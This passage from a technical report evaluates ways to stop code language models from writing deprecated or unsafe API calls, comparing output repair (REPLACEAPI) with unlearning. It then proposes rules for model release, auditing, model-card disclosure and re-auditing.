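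| CodeGen 2B | 88.2 | 38.8 | 66.1 | 23.3 |
| CodeGen 6B | 85.2 | 43.5 | 77.4 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 99.6 | 31.7 | 93.5 | 24.4 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 90.9 | 42.2 | 85.3 | 29.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99.5 | 48.1 | 95.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 97.2 | 20.5 |

REPLACEAPI may remove more deprecated calls than unlearning does. On held-out prompts, the original StarCoder2 wrote the deprecated call 28.14% of the time. If REPLACEAPI fixed 90.9% of those completions, at most 2.6% of all completions would still contain the deprecated call, compared with 3.77% after gradient difference. The replacement rate would rise from 14.49% to about 40%, while gradient difference raised it to 15.14%. These estimates are rough because the rates come from different studies with different sampling, but both studies used the same 145 API pairs and prompts from up-to-date code.

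A completion can contain the right API name and still be wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, REPLACEAPI inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, and CodeGen 2B extended it to `tf.saved_model.load_meta_graph_def`, an incorrect call. REPLACEAPI also can't change anything before the call. If the model writes `U, S, V = torch.svd(A)`, REPLACEAPI changes the line to `U, S, V = torch.linalg.svd(A)`, and `V` now holds the conjugate transpose. The exact-match score ignores the names of returned values, so it would count this line as correct.

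The method always inserts the official replacement, even where another function would suit the program better, so Liu and colleagues' objection to model editing applies here too. In a project pinned to an old version of PyTorch, the repair can break working code unless the list accounts for the installed version.

REPLACEAPI roughly doubles the response time for completions that contain a deprecated call, because they need a second round of generation. Lin and colleagues measured 3.31, 1.83 and 1.87 seconds per sample on three models, compared with 1.56, 0.89 and 0.87 seconds for their editing method, AdaLoRA-L, which needs only one round. If 3% of completions contain a deprecated call, the average delay is about 0.05 seconds at most. Lin and colleagues also found that AdaLoRA-L was better at writing complete calls with the right parameters, while REPLACEAPI was better at leaving other behaviour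 unchanged.

Outsiders couldn't use REPLACEAPI on GPT-3.5 because they had no control over how it generates text, but a company that hosts its own model can. When users download the weights and run the model themselves, REPLACEAPI works only if their software includes it.

### What the other controls miss

Most other controls also work with any model, whether or not it has undergone unlearning.

| Control | What it misses |
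|---|---|
| Prompt that names the current API | APIs that nobody listed, and cases where the model ignores the instruction |
| Current documentation supplied at run time | APIs for which the search finds no page, or a page for the wrong version |
| Linter, which checks code against a list of rules | Calls on objects whose type it can't determine |
| Static security analysis | Flaws that depend on where data comes from or on a missing check |
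| Compiler and run-time warnings | Deprecations announced only in documentation and, in Python, lines that no test runs |

Naming the current API in a prompt helps, but the models in Ashik and colleagues' study adopted a described change only about three quarters of the time. A search can find the right documentation page only after the model has worked out which function it needs. A page that explains how to replace torch.svd also puts the old name in the prompt, where the model can copy it.

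Linters handle method calls such as `rows.append(x)` poorly. This call is normal Python if `rows` is a list, but the Pandas maintainers deprecated and later removed the `append` method for their data tables. If `rows` is a function argument with no stated type, a linter can't determine which one it is. Wang and colleagues' matching tool traces each object back to the line that created it, but they acknowledge that it may still miss some calls. It also checks only for deprecated functions, so it misses deprecated parameters in functions that are still current.

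Combining controls helps less if they miss the same calls. Suppose an unlearned model writes a deprecated call in 5% of completions and a linter misses 10% of such calls. If these failures are independent, 0.5% of completions will contain a deprecated call that the linter misses. But if most of the remaining calls use import aliases that the linter can't detect, the figure could be close to 5%. The developer should therefore run the linter on the unlearned model's output and measure how many deprecated calls it misses.

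### A rule for deciding on a release

If a developer doesn't release the unlearned model, they will usually release the original. A model that has only suppressed torch.svd is still better than the original if its other abilities are intact. Failing a durability test is therefore a reason to make a weaker claim, but not always a reason to cancel the release. The following rule is a proposal.

1. If the unlearned model exceeds the limits for side effects, release the original with output checks, or repeat the unlearning.
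2. Make a separate claim for each file or service, and claim only what its own audit supports.
3. If a call is merely deprecated, release the model and state the conditions under which the call may return.
4. If a call is unsafe in almost every context, as `tempfile.mktemp` is, don't rely on unlearning alone. In a hosted service, block or repair the call in the output. With downloadable weights, advise users to scan the code, and claim that the model avoids the call only if it still does so after fine-tuning and compression.
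5. If the danger depends on the context, as with `pickle.load`, make no claim based on the name of the call. Test whole programs.

The table applies the second step to three ways of releasing a model.

| Strongest claim the audit supports | Hosted, no fine-tuning by customers | Hosted, with fine-tuning by customers | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No claim | No claim | No claim |
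| Default behaviour | Claim covers the service with the tested settings | Claim excludes customers' fine-tuned versions | Claim covers only the exact file tested |
| Durability | Same, plus the tested changes to prompts | Claim extends to the kinds of fine-tuning tested | Claim extends to the tested fine-tuning and compression |
| Deletion | Little practical benefit over durability | Calls could still return if customers' data contains them | Same, and users can still teach the model the call |

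Under this rule, the developer in the previous section's invented audit could host the full-precision model and claim that it rarely writes calls to the 60 listed APIs. The developer could also publish the file, with a warning that fine-tuning on old code brings the calls back.

Deletion matters least for a hosted model, because customers can't change the weights and see only the model's output. A developer with a limited budget should spend it on output checks before paying for a control model that was never trained on the deprecated or unsafe calls.

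### Who should run the audit and what to publish

A separate team within the company can audit a claim that a model rarely writes torch.svd. Booth and colleagues recommend review by a qualified person who wasn't involved in the design, and the same principle makes sense here. Claims about security or deletion need an outside auditor because customers can't easily check them.

The state laws offer sensible rules for choosing an auditor, even where they don't apply. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating a job with the company during the audit.

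Outside auditors can test a model's default behaviour through its public interface, but to test durability and deletion, they have to fine-tune the model and read its activations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, giving a third party access to a model mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can arrange this access before release.

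The model card, a short public description that usually accompanies a model, is the obvious place for the results. StarCoder2's card warns that the generated code may contain bugs or exploits, which is fair but too general to help anyone compare two versions. The transparency reports that Illinois will require cover matters such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions, but not the quality of generated code. For an unlearned code model, the card should include:

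- the original model, the unlearning method and a hash of each file tested;
- the list of APIs, with the library versions to which the claim applies;
- the claim, its limits and the date on which the developer set them;
- deprecated-API and replacement rates for both models, including the worst API;
- side effects, failed tests and any changes that brought a call back;
- who ran the audit and who paid for it.

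The test prompts should stay private, but the auditor can publish a few examples and explain how it collected the rest.

### When to repeat the audit

Library maintainers can make an audit out of date by deprecating more calls, even if nobody changes the model. The PyTorch maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. A model trained in 2020 to prefer the official replacement would have learned to write `torch.lstsq`, which was deprecated the following year. This is a particular risk for CURE, because Tran and colleagues take the preferred API from documentation or a list of replacements.

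| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new library version deprecates or removes an API | Update the list and test the new entries; if a replacement has changed, test that pair again |
| The developer retrains, fine-tunes or unlearns again | The full audit, including the APIs from earlier rounds |
| The developer publishes a new compressed or merged file | Default behaviour and side effects for that file, plus durability if the claim includes it |
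| A hosted service changes its sampling settings, system prompt or output filter | Default behaviour with the new configuration |
| Users report a listed call | New prompts for that API, then for similar ones |

For a hosted model, updating REPLACEAPI's list may take only a few minutes, while a new round of unlearning takes hours of computing and another full audit. So the developer can add newly deprecated calls to the list immediately and save unlearning for occasional larger updates. Users of downloaded weights get neither update until they install a new version, so the model card should give the date of the last audit and the library versions it covered.
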